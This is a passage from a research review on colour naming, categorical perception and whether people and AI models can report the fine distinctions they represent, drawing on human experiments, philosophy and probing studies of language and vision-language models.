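Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated the complexity and accuracy of colour naming in the survey's 110 languages and in American English. Every language was close to the theoretical limit, which is the highest accuracy that any vocabulary of the same complexity could reach. The average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier approach that measured complexity by counting common colour terms. The optimal vocabularies also had category boundaries in similar places to the real ones. In later studies that Xie and Alanwar cite, Zaslavsky and co-authors found near-optimal systems of personal pronouns and of names for containers and animals.

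This finding explains the shape of colour categories better than it explains their number. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, point out that a language with only one word and a language with a different word for every chip would also be on the theoretical limit. Real languages occupy a short stretch near the simple end, where β is between 1 and 1.14, and the theory doesn't explain why they stay there.

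Chaabouni and colleagues looked for a reason by training pairs of neural networks to play a colour game. The Speaker network is shown one of the 330 chips and sends one of 1,024 words, so it could use a different word for every chip. The Listener network is shown that chip and one other, and has to pick the one the Speaker was shown. As in the Category Game, no rule sets how many words the networks use. The team varied how different the two chips had to be, and analysed 60 runs in which the networks succeeded at least 95% of the time.

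All the resulting vocabularies were about as close to the limit as human languages are. Their complexity, between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, was also within the human range, whereas a separate word for every chip would take log₂ 330, or about 8.4 bits. The networks would have won more games with a finer vocabulary. In the hardest version, the best pair won 95.5% of the time using 2.50 bits, while the simplest vocabulary the researchers found that always won needed 5.39 bits.

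Shared vocabularies seem to be coarser than perception because words are discrete. When the Speaker could send blends of several words during training, the vocabularies became more complex, and with the most blending they also became less efficient. Larger Speakers developed even simpler vocabularies when they had to use discrete words, so a lack of computing power doesn't explain the simplicity. This is good evidence that a vocabulary can be coarse even when neither perception nor memory limits it. But each message was a single word, so we can learn little from the experiment about languages in which words combine.

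### Colour words from language models

A language model learns its colour words from human text, so it could have an efficient vocabulary by copying one. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 models to name the 330 colour chips using a fixed list of English terms. Text-only models received each colour as a set of numbers. Many models used a simpler system than English speakers do, and none matched English perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close. Imel and Zaslavsky followed the training of one model, Olmo 2 32B, and found that its match to English improved mostly during instruction tuning, the later stage at which a model learns to follow requests.

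The researchers then tested whether models tend towards efficient categories even when they have none to copy. They gave a model some colours, described only as "features", with randomly assigned invented labels such as "tovo" and "feglu". The model then labelled all 330 colour chips, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. After about four rounds, the labels were close to the theoretical limit of efficiency. Gemini 2.0 developed systems across the full range of complexity found in human colour naming, while the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models ended up with simpler ones.

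Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that those three models were worse at learning from many examples at once. In the condition with 14 labels, the models had to learn from 84 examples, and most of the models quickly fell back on a few broad categories. A model can therefore end up with a coarse vocabulary because it failed to learn a finer one, rather than because the coarse one balances simplicity and accuracy well. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well manage the larger vocabularies.

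### Do language models compress more than people?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked at categories inside language models instead of the words that models choose. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from classic psychology experiments in which people had rated how typical each item was. For each of more than 40 models, they took the vector that represents each item and sorted the vectors into clusters. They scored the clusters with the formula

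L = I(X;C) + β × distortion

Here X is the item and C is the cluster it belongs to, so I(X;C) is the number of bits the cluster gives about the item. *Distortion*, which replaces the accuracy term, is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its cluster. A lower L means a better compromise between these two terms. The team set β to 1.

The clusters matched the human categories moderately well, averaging about 0.55 at each model's best layer on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But the models' vectors matched human judgements of typicality poorly. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so one might expect the vector for "robin" to be closer to the one for "bird". For most models, the correlation between closeness and typicality was below 0.2, while Word2Vec, a much older and simpler method of representing words, reached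 0.35 to 0.44.

The models' clusters also had a lower L than the human categories in every comparison. Shani and colleagues concluded that language models compress aggressively and lose fine distinctions that people keep. Xie and Alanwar repeat this conclusion, but the comparison of L scores doesn't support it.

The clusters came from k-means, which searches for the clusters with the lowest distortion, one of the two terms in L. The human categories had no such advantage, because people didn't choose them to fit the models' vectors. Suppose a model's vector for "whale" is close to its vector for "shark". K-means would group whales with fish and score well, while human categories that group whales with mammals would score worse. The formula also adds bits to squared distances, which depend on the scale of a model's vectors, so a β of 1 doesn't mean the same thing for different models.

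The typicality result is better evidence because it doesn't depend on k-means. However, it compares people's answers with models' internal representations. Shani and colleagues didn't ask the models which birds were typical, and they left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because they couldn't get those models' vectors. The distance between two vectors is also a crude probe, and a model might represent typicality in some other way. A model with a correlation of 0.1 might still answer correctly that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Its answers would contain a distinction that the probe missed, which is the reverse of the usual representation-output gap.

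### When one word isn't enough

Kinship terms show that people can know distinctions that their words leave out. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, give the example of an English speaker who has an older and a younger brother. The word "brother" doesn't distinguish them, so a listener who considers both equally likely lacks 1 bit of information about which one is meant. Vietnamese has a separate word for each. Le and colleagues argue that perceptual uncertainty, which is central to the account of colour naming, makes little sense here, because people don't confuse their brothers. An English speaker who needs to make the distinction can say "older brother".

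People do the same with colours. In a game that Will Monroe and colleagues published in 2017, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, report that the listeners chose correctly 97% of the time when both other colours were clearly different, 90% when one was similar and 83% when both were. Speakers used longer descriptions when the choice was harder. The extra words evidently didn't remove all the difficulty, but listeners still did far better than the 33% they would get by guessing.

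Zhang and colleagues note that a speaker can also choose a more or less precise word for the same colour, such as "magenta" or "purple". The information-bottleneck account gives each language one value of β, but the speakers they studied adjusted their precision to the colours in front of them.

Speakers can also gain precision with a small vocabulary by combining words. In the example with eight shades, two colour words give 1 bit. Adding "yellowish" and "bluish" would divide each half in two, and adding "slightly" and "very" would divide each quarter in two, so a vocabulary of six words instead of eight would be enough to name every shade. The saving grows quickly with the number of shades. With ten such two-way choices, 20 words would cover 1,024 shades.

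Long descriptions take effort, though, and people shorten them when they can. Xie and Alanwar describe an experiment in which partners repeatedly identified the same abstract figures. One figure was first described as a person ice skating with both arms stuck out in front, and after several rounds it was called just "the ice skater". New names can therefore begin as descriptions, and two speakers can agree on one before the rest of their community does.

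### "That shade"

Philosophers also debate whether people's concepts are as fine-grained as their perception. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans questioned whether people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. If they don't, they can apparently experience differences that they have no concepts for. Philosophers call this the argument from *fineness of grain*.

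John McDowell replies that people do have concepts for everything they perceive, a view Abath discusses in *Nonconceptual Content and Recognitional Capacities*. Someone looking at a paint sample can think of its colour as "that shade", and this concept is exactly as precise as the experience. Bermúdez and Cahen (2024) explain in *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content* that McDowell later changed the wording to "coloured thus", after Christopher Peacocke objected to using a general concept like "shade".

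Sean Kelly's objection in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* applies to either wording. Kelly argues that to have a concept of a shade, a person must be able to recognise it again. Seeing the shade doesn't require this. A person could therefore see a difference between two shades without having a concept for each, even a concept like "that shade".

Diana Raffman's version of the argument relies on evidence about memory. People can tell two very similar colours apart side by side, but when they see one after the other with a delay between them, they often can't say whether the colour has changed. If having a concept requires remembering what it applies to, people have fewer colour concepts than colour experiences. Some philosophers reject that requirement and hold that a person can keep thinking about "that shade" after the sample has gone, even without being able to pick it out again.

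The disagreement is mainly about what it takes to have a concept. The facts about memory don't settle that question, but memory does limit what people can report. The phrase "that shade" contains almost no information about the colour, but it works in a paint shop because the shop assistant can see the sample too. A customer who left the sample at home has only a rough memory of the colour and some general words for it, even if an hour earlier she could easily have told the sample from a similar one.

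### Answers longer than a word

A vision-language model has some advantages over this customer. The activations for an image normally remain available while the model writes its answer, so it doesn't have to rely on a fading memory of the colour. It can also say where in the picture a colour is, or give a colour code. The six-digit codes used on web pages have 256 levels each of red, green and blue, which makes about 16.8 million colours. That is more than the highest estimate of how many colours people can discriminate.

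A numerical colour code helps only if the model has learned how the code relates to its own representation of colour. Imel and Zaslavsky gave their models the same colour chips in two numerical systems, the red, green and blue values common on computers and CIELAB. Distances in CIELAB match human perception better, but every model had difficulty naming colours from it. A numerical system is also a vocabulary, and a model can learn to use one without learning another. The experiment tested whether models could name colours from codes, and they might be better or worse at producing codes for colours.

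A researcher who accepts only a single word or a choice from a list may create a gap between what a model represents and what it reports, because the answer format limits the report. If a model can answer freely and knows the word "yellower" but still can't say which of two greens is yellower, the lack of a separate name for each green doesn't explain the failure.

A better test would let the model describe a sample at any length, then give the description to a listener who has to pick that sample out from similar ones. If the listener succeeds where a one-word answer failed, the model had access to the distinction and needed more words to express it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the information might not reach the part of the model that writes the answer, or the distinction might be as hard to describe as it is to name. For example, ordinary words can describe how two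 greens differ but may not be enough to distinguish two irregular squiggles.

Pointing works for a difference in a picture because the listener can look at the same picture. But a listener can't see a model's internal states, so to report a difference between two of them, the model has to rely on words whose meanings people settled without seeing those states.

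## Human experiments on naming and discrimination

An agent in the Category Game keeps its fine distinctions whatever words it learns. In Steels and Belpaeme's simulation, learning to talk changes how an agent divides up colours. Psychologists have been trying since the 1950s to find out which model is closer to how people work, first with speech sounds and then mostly with colours.

### What listeners hear within a category

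In 1957, Alvin Liberman and colleagues gave the first demonstration of categorical perception, using artificial syllables that changed in even steps from "b" through "d" to "g". *Human Perception as a Phenomenon of Quantization* reports that listeners switched quite suddenly from hearing "b" to hearing "d" at one point in the series, and from "d" to "g" at another. *Misconceptions about colour categories* explains that they were also more accurate at telling two syllables apart when the pair crossed one of these borders.

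One possible reason is that listeners hear only the category and lose everything else about the sound. This idea makes an exact prediction. Suppose a listener hears sound A, then sound B, then a repeat of one of them, and has to say which one it was. If she gave A and B different labels, she picks the one whose label matches the repeat. If she gave them the same label, she has to guess. Let a be the probability that she labels A as "b" on any one hearing, and let b be the same probability for B. Her expected share of correct answers is then

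P = ½ [1 + (a − b)²]

If she calls A "b" 95% of the time and B "b" 85% of the time, she should be right on 50.5% of trials, barely better than guessing. If the figures are 85% and 15%, she should be right on 74.5%.

The strict test of categorical perception is whether people tell sounds apart only as well as their labels predict. If they do better, they must have heard something that the labels leave out. Listeners often do better, especially with sounds from the same category, according to *How musical experience affects tone perception efficiency by musicians*. The prediction is most accurate for consonants like "b" and "d" and less accurate for vowels.

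McMurray (2022) argues in *The myth of categorical perception* that listeners keep graded differences even within consonant categories. A discrimination task can hide these differences, because the listener has to remember the first sound until the last one arrives, and a label is easier to remember than a sound.

Eye tracking avoids this problem. *Moving away from deficiency models* describes an experiment in which listeners heard a word somewhere between "beach" and "peach" and clicked on the matching picture. The words differed in voice onset time, the delay between the opening of the lips and the start of the voice, which is longer for "p". Listeners looked at the peach more when the delay was 10 milliseconds than when it was zero, even on trials where they clicked on the beach. Their eye movements therefore reflected a difference within the category that their clicks did not show.

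Speech categories seem sharp partly because experiments make listeners choose between two labels. A listener who calls a sound "b" on 60% of trials may hear it as slightly more like "b" every time, or as a clear "b" on some trials and a clear "p" on others. *The consistency of categorization-consistency in speech perception* explains that a rating scale can separate these cases because it shows whether the listener gives the same in-between rating each time. *Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years* found that children's categories become more graded and more consistent as they grow up, so graded answers are not just a sign of a noisy or immature system.

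### The two Russian blues

Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. If names sharpen perception, Russian speakers should be better than English speakers at telling apart blues on either side of that border. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, tested this with a task that needs almost no memory.

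Participants saw three blue squares, one above the other two, and pressed a key to show which of the lower squares was identical to the top one. The squares stayed on the screen until the participant answered. At the end, participants sorted all 20 blues used in the experiment into *goluboy* and *siniy*, or into light and dark blue, so that the researchers could locate each person's border between the two categories.

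When the two lower squares were close in colour, Russian speakers took an average of 1,288 milliseconds if the colours had the same Russian name and 1,164 if they had different names, an advantage of 124 milliseconds. English speakers had no reliable advantage. Neither group had one when the colours were further apart.

Winawer and colleagues then gave participants a second task to do at the same time. When Russian speakers silently rehearsed an eight-digit number, their advantage disappeared. They were 64 milliseconds slower across the border, though this reversal could have been due to chance. When they had to remember a pattern of black squares in a grid, they kept an advantage of 109 milliseconds. The two extra tasks were about equally difficult, so distraction alone doesn't explain the difference.

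Rehearsing a number can't change a person's eyesight, so if Russian had permanently sharpened its speakers' vision at the border, they should have kept their advantage while rehearsing. Names seem to have helped them decide, but only when their language system wasn't occupied with something else. So even taken at face value, the experiment is evidence for treating perception and naming as separate. English speakers could also see the difference between light and dark blue, and they put the border in almost exactly the same place as Russian speakers did.

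With similar colours and no second task, Russian speakers were faster across the border than within a category, but less accurate (87% correct versus 93%). Winawer and colleagues argue that people weren't simply trading accuracy for speed, because the accuracy difference hardly changed between the number task and the grid task, while the speed difference changed a lot.

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the main task with 40 trials for each pair of colours instead of the original four. They compared 17 Russian speakers with 18 English-speaking controls in Aberdeen, then tested 20 Russian speakers in Moscow in a preregistered experiment. They found no speed advantage at the border between the two blues in either experiment.

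They suggest that dark colours produced the original result. On a light background, two dark blues can be harder to tell apart than two light ones, even when the difference in brightness is the same. The Russian speakers in the 2007 experiment were slower overall than the English speakers, and slow responders tend to show larger differences between easy and hard trials. Very slow answers to dark pairs with the same name could therefore have looked like an advantage for pairs with different names. People in Aberdeen did take longer over the darker pairs.

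This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The dark pairs were just as dark while people rehearsed numbers, so their darkness doesn't explain why the advantage disappeared during that task but not during the grid task. Martinovic and colleagues didn't repeat either task. The Aberdeen experiment also left out five of the original blues, and most of its Russian speakers had grown up bilingual in the Baltic states. But the Moscow experiment doesn't have the problem with bilingual speakers, and its null result makes a large or dependable effect unlikely.

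Language did affect how people named the colours. Russian speakers switched from *siniy* to *goluboy* over a narrower range of shades than English speakers did from "dark blue" to "light blue". But the border moved easily. When the Moscow participants saw light blues more often than dark ones, they called some medium shades *siniy* that they would otherwise have called *goluboy*. A person can therefore give the same shade different names on different occasions without any change in eyesight. The border between *goluboy* and green didn't move this way.

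### Making the differences equal

A fair test of whether colour names affect discrimination needs pairs of colours that are equally different, whether or not the two colours in a pair share a name. If a blue and a green are further apart than two greens, people will find the blue and green easier to tell apart whatever language they speak. Many early experiments chose colours by their steps on standard colour charts, where equal steps aren't guaranteed to be equally easy to see.

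In *Categorical sensitivity to color differences* (2013), Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner directly measured the just noticeable difference, the smallest difference a person can see, around a full circle of hues. If colour names sharpened vision, this difference should shrink at every border between names. It shrank only at the blue–green and orange–pink borders, and these also lined up with the directions in which early visual processing is most sensitive. That processing compares signals from different types of cone in the eye. With darker colours, the borders between names moved substantially, but the pattern of just noticeable differences didn't move with them.

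That last result is especially hard to explain if names determine what people can see. It also casts doubt on earlier work, much of which used the blue–green border. Aizenman and colleagues point out that category effects at that border often disappear when researchers make the colours equally easy to tell apart.

Names seem to matter more when people have to respond quickly to differences they can easily see. In *Categorical facilitation with equally discriminable colors*, Witzel and Gegenfurtner gave people pairs of colours separated by equal numbers of just noticeable differences. Inexperienced participants did better when the two colours were on opposite sides of a category border for pink, orange, yellow, green and purple, but the results for blue were contradictory. Participants who had practised the task were much faster, no less accurate, and had no consistent advantage at the borders.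 Witzel and Gegenfurtner concluded that names help people who pay attention to the categories, but not people who respond automatically to what they see.

Results from other measures fit this explanation. Witzel, in *Category effects on colour discrimination*, compared experiments on sensitivity, speed and the apparent size of colour differences, and found robust category effects only in the speed of untrained participants. Simon Cropper and colleagues, whose work Martinovic and colleagues review, used the same pairs of colours in a discrimination task and a categorisation task. Colour categories did not affect d′, the measure of sensitivity. Similarly, in *Language and Color Perception*, Korean and English speakers had the same discrimination thresholds, but only Korean speakers had an advantage at a border that exists only in Korean.

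Some recent evidence favours an effect of language. Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues (2025), in *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search*, tested speakers of Otjihimba, the language of the Himba people of Namibia. The boundary between the Otjihimba colour words *serandu* and *burou* falls in a region where English speakers use "purple", "lilac" and "pink". Participants saw a ring of 12 coloured squares and indicated which side of the screen the odd one out was on.

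Himba participants were 47 milliseconds faster when the two colours had different names in Otjihimba than when they had the same name. British participants were also faster on the pairs with different Otjihimba names, by 16 milliseconds, although all of the pairs probably had different names in English. Those 16 milliseconds give a rough idea of how much easier these colours were to tell apart, whatever their names, and Otjihimba names may account for some or all of the other 31. Himba participants were slower overall, which tends to enlarge differences, but their gain was still larger as a share of response time, at about 5.5% compared with 2.8% for the British group.

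This is better evidence for an effect of names than the original Russian result, because nobody could easily name 12 squares in under a second and then compare the names. But the colours were about nine just noticeable differences apart, by the researchers' own measure, so the task didn't test the smallest differences people can see. Wakui and colleagues suggest that people use categories by default when they compare clearly visible colours, and can switch to a finer comparison when a task requires it. On this account, an Otjihimba speaker can have an advantage at the border between two colour categories and still be able to distinguish colours within each category.

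### Remembering a shade and its category

Categories have more influence when people reproduce colours from memory. In *Why some colors appear more memorable than others*, Bae, Olkkonen and colleagues (2015) asked people to reproduce colours from a set of 180. People's answers were biased away from the borders and towards the centre of each category, whereas errors should fall evenly on both sides of the correct colour if people remember only the shade. The answers still depended on the particular shade, so people were not remembering only a category such as green. Bae and colleagues concluded that people store both the category and the shade.

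*The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* uses a related idea, the category adjustment model, to explain differences between languages. In its simplest form, a person's answer is a weighted average:

answer = w × remembered shade + (1 − w) × centre of the category

w = s² / (s² + n²)

Here s is how widely the shades in the category are spread, and n is how uncertain the person's memory of the shade is, both as standard deviations. For example, suppose the centre of green is at 0 on a hue scale, and a person saw a bluish green at 20. If s is 12 and n is 6, then w is 0.8 and the average answer is 16. If a delay doubles the uncertainty to 12, w falls to 0.5 and the average answer falls to 10.

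The bias is useful because people remember a shade more accurately, on average, when they combine a vague memory of it with what they know about greens in general. It also makes them remember two shades on opposite sides of a colour border as more different than they are, so the shades are easier to tell apart in a memory test. English speakers do better in such tests when one colour is green and the other blue, and speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better across the borders between their own colour terms. The bias can explain both results without any difference in eyesight between the two groups.

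Bae and colleagues found the same pattern without a delay, so they traced the bias to perception. Even if the bias starts there, someone who matches every bluish green with a slightly more typical green may still notice which of two samples is bluer. Like a misplaced threshold, the bias changes the answer without necessarily reducing sensitivity.

### Categories without names

In all of these experiments, people had both colour categories and names for them, so it is hard to say which had an effect. Researchers could separate the two by studying a stroke patient, RDS. *Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming* (Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues, 2019) reports that damage to the left side of his brain had disconnected the areas that respond to colour from the language system. He had great difficulty naming colours such as red, blue and green, though he could still name black,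 white and grey.

In a study described in *Language may not be needed for the brain to categorize objects*, researchers asked RDS to name 34 colour patches. In a separate task that needed no words, they showed him discs with two colours each and asked him to find the ones whose colours belonged to the same category, such as two shades of blue. He did much better at this than at naming. He can't have relied on eyesight alone, because he had to group shades that look different.

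This suggests a third level between discrimination and words, where a person treats different shades as the same kind of colour without necessarily having access to a name for it. The Category Game has no such level, because an agent that lost its words would also lose its groups of shades.

Semantic dementia gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean. *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming* describes patients with the disease who could still tell similar colours apart but had trouble sorting clearly different colours into categories. Discrimination can apparently survive when grouping fails, and grouping can itself survive the loss of naming. The separation wasn't perfect, since these patients also had poorer perception and memory of colours between the primary ones.

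RDS is only one patient, and his ability to categorise was relatively well preserved but not intact. He had also used colour names for most of his life before the stroke. In *Language and perceptual categorisation*, Davidoff argues that people derive their perceptual categories from the words of their language, and RDS could have formed his categories this way and kept them after losing access to the names. Some studies have found colour categories in infants before they learn language, which would count against Davidoff's view, but RDS's case can't settle where categories come from. It does show that a person can use a category without being able to name it, so a researcher who finds that an AI model groups similar inputs together shouldn't assume that the model can name the group.

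### Describing a face

Putting something into words can also make it harder to recognise. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some participants then described the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup. This effect is called verbal overshadowing. It may occur because a description leaves out most of what makes a face recognisable, and people then rely more on the description and less on what they saw.

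Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect, as Schooler (2014) acknowledged, so many laboratories repeated the experiment together. In *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) found a much smaller effect when participants described the robber straight after the video. These participants were 4 percentage points less likely than the control group to choose him. When participants waited 20 minutes before describing him, they were 16 points less likely to choose him.

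The effect is therefore real, but smaller than the original study suggested and very sensitive to timing. If the description had permanently replaced the memory of the face, an early description should have done about as much damage as a late one. Participants who gave the early description did another task before the lineup, which may have given the effect time to wear off. Describing the robber may also have made some participants more reluctant to choose anyone, since they could say that he wasn't there. In that case, their decision threshold would have become stricter without any loss of memory.

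For people, the two-level picture is most accurate at the limits of discrimination, where names have little or no measurable effect. It is less accurate when people have to answer quickly, remember what they saw or describe it, because categories and words then influence tasks that seem to depend only on perception. It also does not account for categories like those RDS kept, which were coarser than the distinctions he could see but no longer had usable names.

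## Psychophysical tests of AI models

Researchers can test AI models the same way they test people, by changing a stimulus in small steps and noting where the name given to it changes. They can also measure the distance between a model's activations for two shades of blue, whereas a psychologist has to infer from people's answers how different the shades look to them.

### What vision-language models call colours

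Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed six VLMs 957 plain colour patches and asked, "What would you call this color?" The models answered in their own words, 100 times for each patch. The models shared 21 terms: the eleven basic English colour terms plus peach, magenta, lavender, teal, turquoise, olive, maroon, tan, coral and beige. These terms made up 67.7% of all answers.

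Two of the models, GLM4.1V and MiniCPM-V 4.5, used the shared terms more than 88% of the time. Qwen2.5 and JanusPro used them only about half the time, mostly because they added modifiers, as in "light blue". GLM4.1V called many different blues simply "blue".

The choice of words depends heavily on the language model. The team compared four versions of InternVL that had the same vision encoder but language models of different sizes. The 21 shared terms made up 73% of answers from the smallest version, 60% from the 8-billion-parameter version and 79% from the largest. Word choice also varied with the object. When the researchers rendered objects in all 957 colours, InternVL3 used modifiers in 54% of its answers about sofas but only 6.4% of its answers about cubes. A model can evidently make a distinction for one object and leave it out for another.

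To find out what influences the choice of name, Gomez-Villa and colleagues calculated how much information a name gives about a colour's hue, saturation and brightness. Hue accounted for 58% to 74% of the total for the shared terms, and 51% to 53% for names with modifiers. The lower share for names with modifiers makes sense, because words like "light" and "dark" describe brightness. However, the researchers divided hue into 20 bins and the other two properties into 10 each. Finer bins can hold more information, so the method probably exaggerates hue's share.

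In other languages, the models shared 22 colour terms in Chinese, 13 in Spanish and only six in French, which Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute to differences in training data. But these counts measure how far the models agree with each other, not how many colours they can name. The French list, for example, doesn't include *vert*, even though green was the most common answer in French.

### Colour inside the vision encoder

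People's colour categories overlap. A dark, greyish red may belong partly to "red", "dark red" and "grey". *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared eleven vision encoders with COLIBRI, a model of these overlapping categories based on a survey of 2,496 people. COLIBRI gives every colour a degree of membership in each of 86 categories. For each pair of the 330 World Color Survey colour chips, the researchers compared the distance between the chips in each encoder with the difference between their COLIBRI memberships.

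Colours in different categories usually look different anyway, so an encoder could score well just by tracking ordinary colour differences. To remove this effect, Igali and Shamoi calculated a partial correlation:

p = (r_MH − r_MD × r_HD) / √[(1 − r_MD²)(1 − r_HD²)]

Here M is the encoder, H is the human categories, D is a standard measure of colour difference, and each r is the correlation between two of them. If r_MH were 0.6 and the other two correlations 0.5, p would be about 0.47.

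The two versions of MAE, which learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, scored 0.47 and 0.46. No other encoder scored above 0.28. Encoders that learned from images paired with text were no closer to the human categories than the rest, and one scored about zero. They also matched the human categories better in early layers than in later ones. If learning words pulled an encoder's colours towards human categories, one would expect the opposite.

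Igali and Shamoi suggest that MAE has to preserve colour in detail to reconstruct an image. The colour format may also have helped MAE, because COLIBRI calculates its categories from the red, green and blue values that MAE learns to reconstruct, while the measure of colour difference is based on CIELAB. The encoders also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of language.

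Language training may have more effect on which colours an encoder keeps. In photographs, probes of the text-trained encoders identified the main object's colour 12 to 14 percentage points more accurately than the background's. For MAE, the difference was at most 2 points.

*Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) tested finer colour differences, but its results are harder to interpret. Ehab and colleagues sampled 500 colours around each of 18 reference colours, half of them inside the region that people can't distinguish from the reference. They then measured the overlap between this half and the 250 colours that an encoder placed closest to the reference, dividing the number of colours in both sets by the number in either. The best of more than 50 encoders scored about 0.22, and they concluded that encoders match human thresholds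 poorly. But picking 250 colours at random would put about 125 in both sets and 375 in either, for a score of 0.33. A best score below chance suggests an error in the calculation or its description, so the result is not good evidence about encoders' colour thresholds.

### Surfaces with a slant

Colour has few everyday names, but slant can be reported in degrees. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) showed VLMs images of two flat surfaces that meet in a fold, like an open greeting card. The fold is either a ridge pointing towards the viewer or a valley pointing away. Polka dots cover both surfaces, and their changes in size and shape are the only clue to the slant. People's estimates average only about 56% of the true slant, but they change smoothly with it. People distinguish ridges from valleys about 86% of the time.

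The models had to answer with a number from −90° for the deepest valley to +90° for the sharpest ridge. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave only three different answers to 400 test images, and it gave one of them 208 times. Rewording the question, explaining the visual clues or adding four solved examples didn't help. Twelve other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also favoured a few values. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered −45° for 301 images. None of the twelve did much better than chance at telling ridges from valleys.

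The researchers then trained a probe on the visual tokens that the language model receives, using 2,000 labelled images. The probe explained 83% of the variance in slant for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 89% for both LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself to answer the question. The table compares its answers with the probe's on the 400 test images. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

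| Source of the estimates | Different values | Images given the most common value | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 3 | 208 | 48.3° |
| Model after 3 epochs | 38 | 114 | 18.9° |
| Model after 10 epochs | 70 | 30 | 5.6° |
| Model after 100 epochs | 171 | 10 | 4.7° |
| Probe of the untrained model | At least 333 | Not reported | 14.5° |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the visual tokens contain the slant but the language model fails to express it as a graded answer. This is probably right, but the probe's scores for slant are weak evidence. A linear probe gives a different number for almost every image, even when its estimates are poor. The slants also fall into two widely separated groups, with averages of about −51° for valleys and +34° for ridges. A rule that only distinguished valleys from ridges and assigned each image its group's average would explain about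 93% of the variance, more than any of the three probes did.

A second measurement is more convincing. The *optical slant* determines how the dots change across the surface, and relates to the physical slant as follows:

physical slant of a ridge = optical slant − (field of view / 4)

physical slant of a valley = optical slant + (field of view / 4)

These formulas give the size of the slant, and the minus sign for valleys is added afterwards. Optical slant runs from 25° to 60° for both ridges and valleys, so a probe can't estimate it only by telling them apart. The Qwen probe explained 98.8% of the variance in optical slant, with a typical error of just over 1°. The tokens therefore contain graded information about the surface.

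The model has words for 37 and 42, and for "ridge" and "valley", so a missing word can't explain its poor answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked only which kind of fold an image showed, the models were right about half the time and gave the same answer to around 90% of images. The Qwen probe was right 96% of the time. A misplaced threshold could explain some of this difference, but the researchers compared the models' answers rather than the logits behind them.

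The probe also had an advantage, since it learned from 2,000 labelled images and the untrained model had at most four. After training on labelled images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B made smaller errors than the probe and distinguished ridges from valleys 96.8% of the time. It gave 171 different answers, which is close to the most a perfect model would give, since the test images have only 200 different slants. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless emphasise that its answers still clustered. Before training, the model seems mainly to have lacked a learned connection between its visual information and the numbers.

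### Graded answers to other questions

Models can give graded answers about some other visual properties. In an experiment by Yang and Chen (2026), in *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up...*, GPT-5.5 assigned a number to a reference image, such as a line, and then rated a second image on the same scale. They fitted the answers with a formula from human psychophysics:

answer = k × magnitude^α

When the exponent α is 1, a line twice as long gets a number twice as high, but when α is 0.88, the number is only 1.84 times as high. α was between 0.985 and 1.001 for length, area, angle and the density of lines in a pattern, and about 0.88 for lightness. Slant may still be difficult for GPT-5.5, because length and angle are drawn directly in the image, while the model has to infer slant from the dots.

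GPT-5.5 did much worse with three colour scales, where its numbers tended to fall as the researchers' values rose. On the grey scale, for example, it gave higher numbers to lighter patches, but the researchers had assigned higher values to darker ones, and the images didn't show which end was high. A model can therefore distinguish colours well and still seem to get them wrong because it uses a different scale from the experimenter.

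As with speech sounds, a model's answers can switch suddenly even when the underlying signal changes gradually. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) changed the contrast, size or shape of objects in small steps and asked VLMs to choose between two answers. In Qwen 2.5, the difference between the two answers' logits changed steadily with the stimulus. In the size task, the model was biased against answering "below", so its answers switched at the wrong point, but the logits still tracked the difference in size.

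### The step from 9 to 10

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for category boundaries that appear inside models but not in their answers. The stimuli were numbers written in digits. The step from 9 to 10 is the same size as the step from 8 to 9, but it also adds a digit.

Cacioli tested six language models with between 3.8 and 9.2 billion parameters, placing each number from 4 to 20 in several sentences. At each layer, he averaged a number's activations across the sentences and calculated the distance between every pair of numbers. He then tested which of two formulas better predicted the ranking of these distances:

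continuous: d = |ln a − ln b|

boundary-boosted: d = |ln a − ln b| + 1 if a and b have different numbers of digits

With the continuous formula, 9 and 10 are 0.11 apart, while 10 and 20 are 0.69 apart. With the boosted formula, 9 and 10 are 1.11 apart, so 10 is closer to 20 than to 9.

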